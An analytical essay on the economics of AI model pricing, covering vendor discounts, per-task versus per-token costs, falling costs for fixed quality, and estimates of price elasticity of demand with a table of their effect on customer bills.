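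Resellers such as Replit probably respond more to price than most customers do. Tokens are one of their largest costs, and their software can already call several vendors' models. A bank whose staff have learned to use one chatbot takes longer to switch vendors.

Anthropic gave up a lot of profit by refusing to match OpenAI's offer to Replit. If serving costs 15% to 25% of list price, a token sold at 30% off still earns a margin of 64% to 79%. But other customers would have asked for the same terms, and Anthropic could not afford to give them to everyone. With chips in short supply, it could also hope to sell the same capacity to another customer at a higher price.

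### Anthropic's larger discounts

By late November, Anthropic had become more willing to discount. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets*, relays a report by The Information that some large customers could get more than 30% off. Some could also get credits of up to $2,000 per user to try products for people who do not write code. To get the largest discounts, customers have to prove that a set share of their AI budget goes to Anthropic.

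A discount based on share works differently from one based on volume. Suppose a company needs tokens with a list price of $10 million and can buy them from either vendor, and Anthropic offers 15% off normally or 30% off if it gets at least 80% of the work. Buying 70% of the tokens from Anthropic costs $5.95 million and buying 80% costs $5.6 million, so the company gets an extra $1 million of tokens at list price while paying Anthropic $350,000 less.

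OpenAI could not win back that last $1 million of work even by doing it for free. It would have to offer a large enough discount on everything else it sells to the company, or persuade the company to move most of its work. The company gets a lower price now but loses the experience with a second vendor that would help it negotiate the next contract.

Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At the same level of use, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion without the cuts and discounts instead of $17.0 billion, so customers paid about 3% less on average.

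That figure probably understates the effect of the autumn cuts, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter and Fable 5.1 for only the last month. If prices were 20% lower on half of the third quarter's sales for a full three months, revenue would fall by $1.7 billion before counting any extra use.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper work

A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill. Uber's formula for AI spending comes down to three terms:

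spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

The last two terms determine the price of a task, and one can rise while the other falls. Vanta noticed that Opus 4.7 used more tokens than Opus 4.6, which made it 30% to 40% more expensive per task at the same token prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. A 20% cut in token prices would not have fully offset that increase.

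Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) finds that Opus 5.5's 40% saving holds at the default effort level, but that the model costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort. An employer that upgrades and lets everyone choose maximum effort could therefore pay more.

Epoch AI instead tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which it estimates falls about 13-fold a year. OpenAI claims a similar drop for GPT-5.6 Luna, saying it matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a reduction of roughly 17-fold.

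A company content with last year's quality would pay over 90% less for the same work after a year. Few companies' bills have fallen that much, because companies tend to move to better models as they come out, and the price of the best model falls much more slowly than the price of any fixed level of quality.

A company running the coding job could spend its savings on quality. A thousand such jobs a month cost $2,720 on Opus 5 in July. The same jobs cost $1,610 on Opus 5.5 and $2,650 on the more expensive Fable 5.2, so the company could move up a tier in November for slightly less than it paid in July.

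Data from Vercel, which gives developers access to many vendors' models through one service, fits this pattern. Woolf reports that the average cost per token there fell to 43% of its April level by the autumn while total spending rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. The data doesn't show how an individual company's bill changed, because some of the growth could come from new customers and some of the fall in average cost from people choosing cheaper models. In Ramp's data, by contrast, engineering teams' spending fell even as their use grew.

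### How use responds to price

The elasticity of demand measures how much use changes in response to a price change. If a 1% lower price leads to 0.5% more use, the elasticity is 0.5. A price cut lowers the customer's total bill if the elasticity is below one, but if it is above one, use grows enough to raise the bill.

Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report compared the tasks that businesses gave Claude through the API. After allowing for other differences between tasks, it found that a task costing 1% more was about 0.29% less common. This suggests that businesses care much more about what a model can do than about its price, although the report compared different tasks at one time and did not measure how use changed when prices changed. A long coding job, for example, costs more than a short summary mainly because it uses more tokens, and it may also be worth more.

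*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many vendors' models. Its preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. The paper concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which people consume more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use.

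The two estimates imply very different bills. If elasticity stays constant, a price cut of d changes the bill to this multiple of its old level:

new bill ÷ old bill = (1 − d)^(1 − elasticity)

| Price cut | Elasticity of 0.29 | Elasticity of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Bill falls 15% | Bill rises 2% |
| 40% | Bill falls 30% | Bill rises 5% |
| 80% | Bill falls 68% | Bill rises 17% |

Neither estimate is a reliable forecast for one employer. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a line of code, so when one model gets cheaper, some of its extra use comes from rivals. OpenRouter told The Information that OpenAI's discounts led more of its customers to choose OpenAI's models, which could happen even if total AI use did not rise. But a short-run estimate leaves out products that a company builds a year later because tokens have become cheap enough.

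The estimates also help explain why vendors compete for customers. If serving costs are 15% of the old price, a vendor that cuts its price by 20% needs use to rise by 31% to keep the same profit. At an elasticity of 1.1, use rises by only about 28%, so the vendor loses a little profit unless serving also gets cheaper or the lower price takes enough work from a rival.

Staff using coding agents may respond even less directly to price cuts, because their employer pays the bill. An engineer who never reaches a spending cap has no reason to use more when prices fall, so the employer keeps the saving. An engineer who reaches a $1,500 cap every month can use 67% more tokens after a 40% price cut, and the employer will still pay $1,500.
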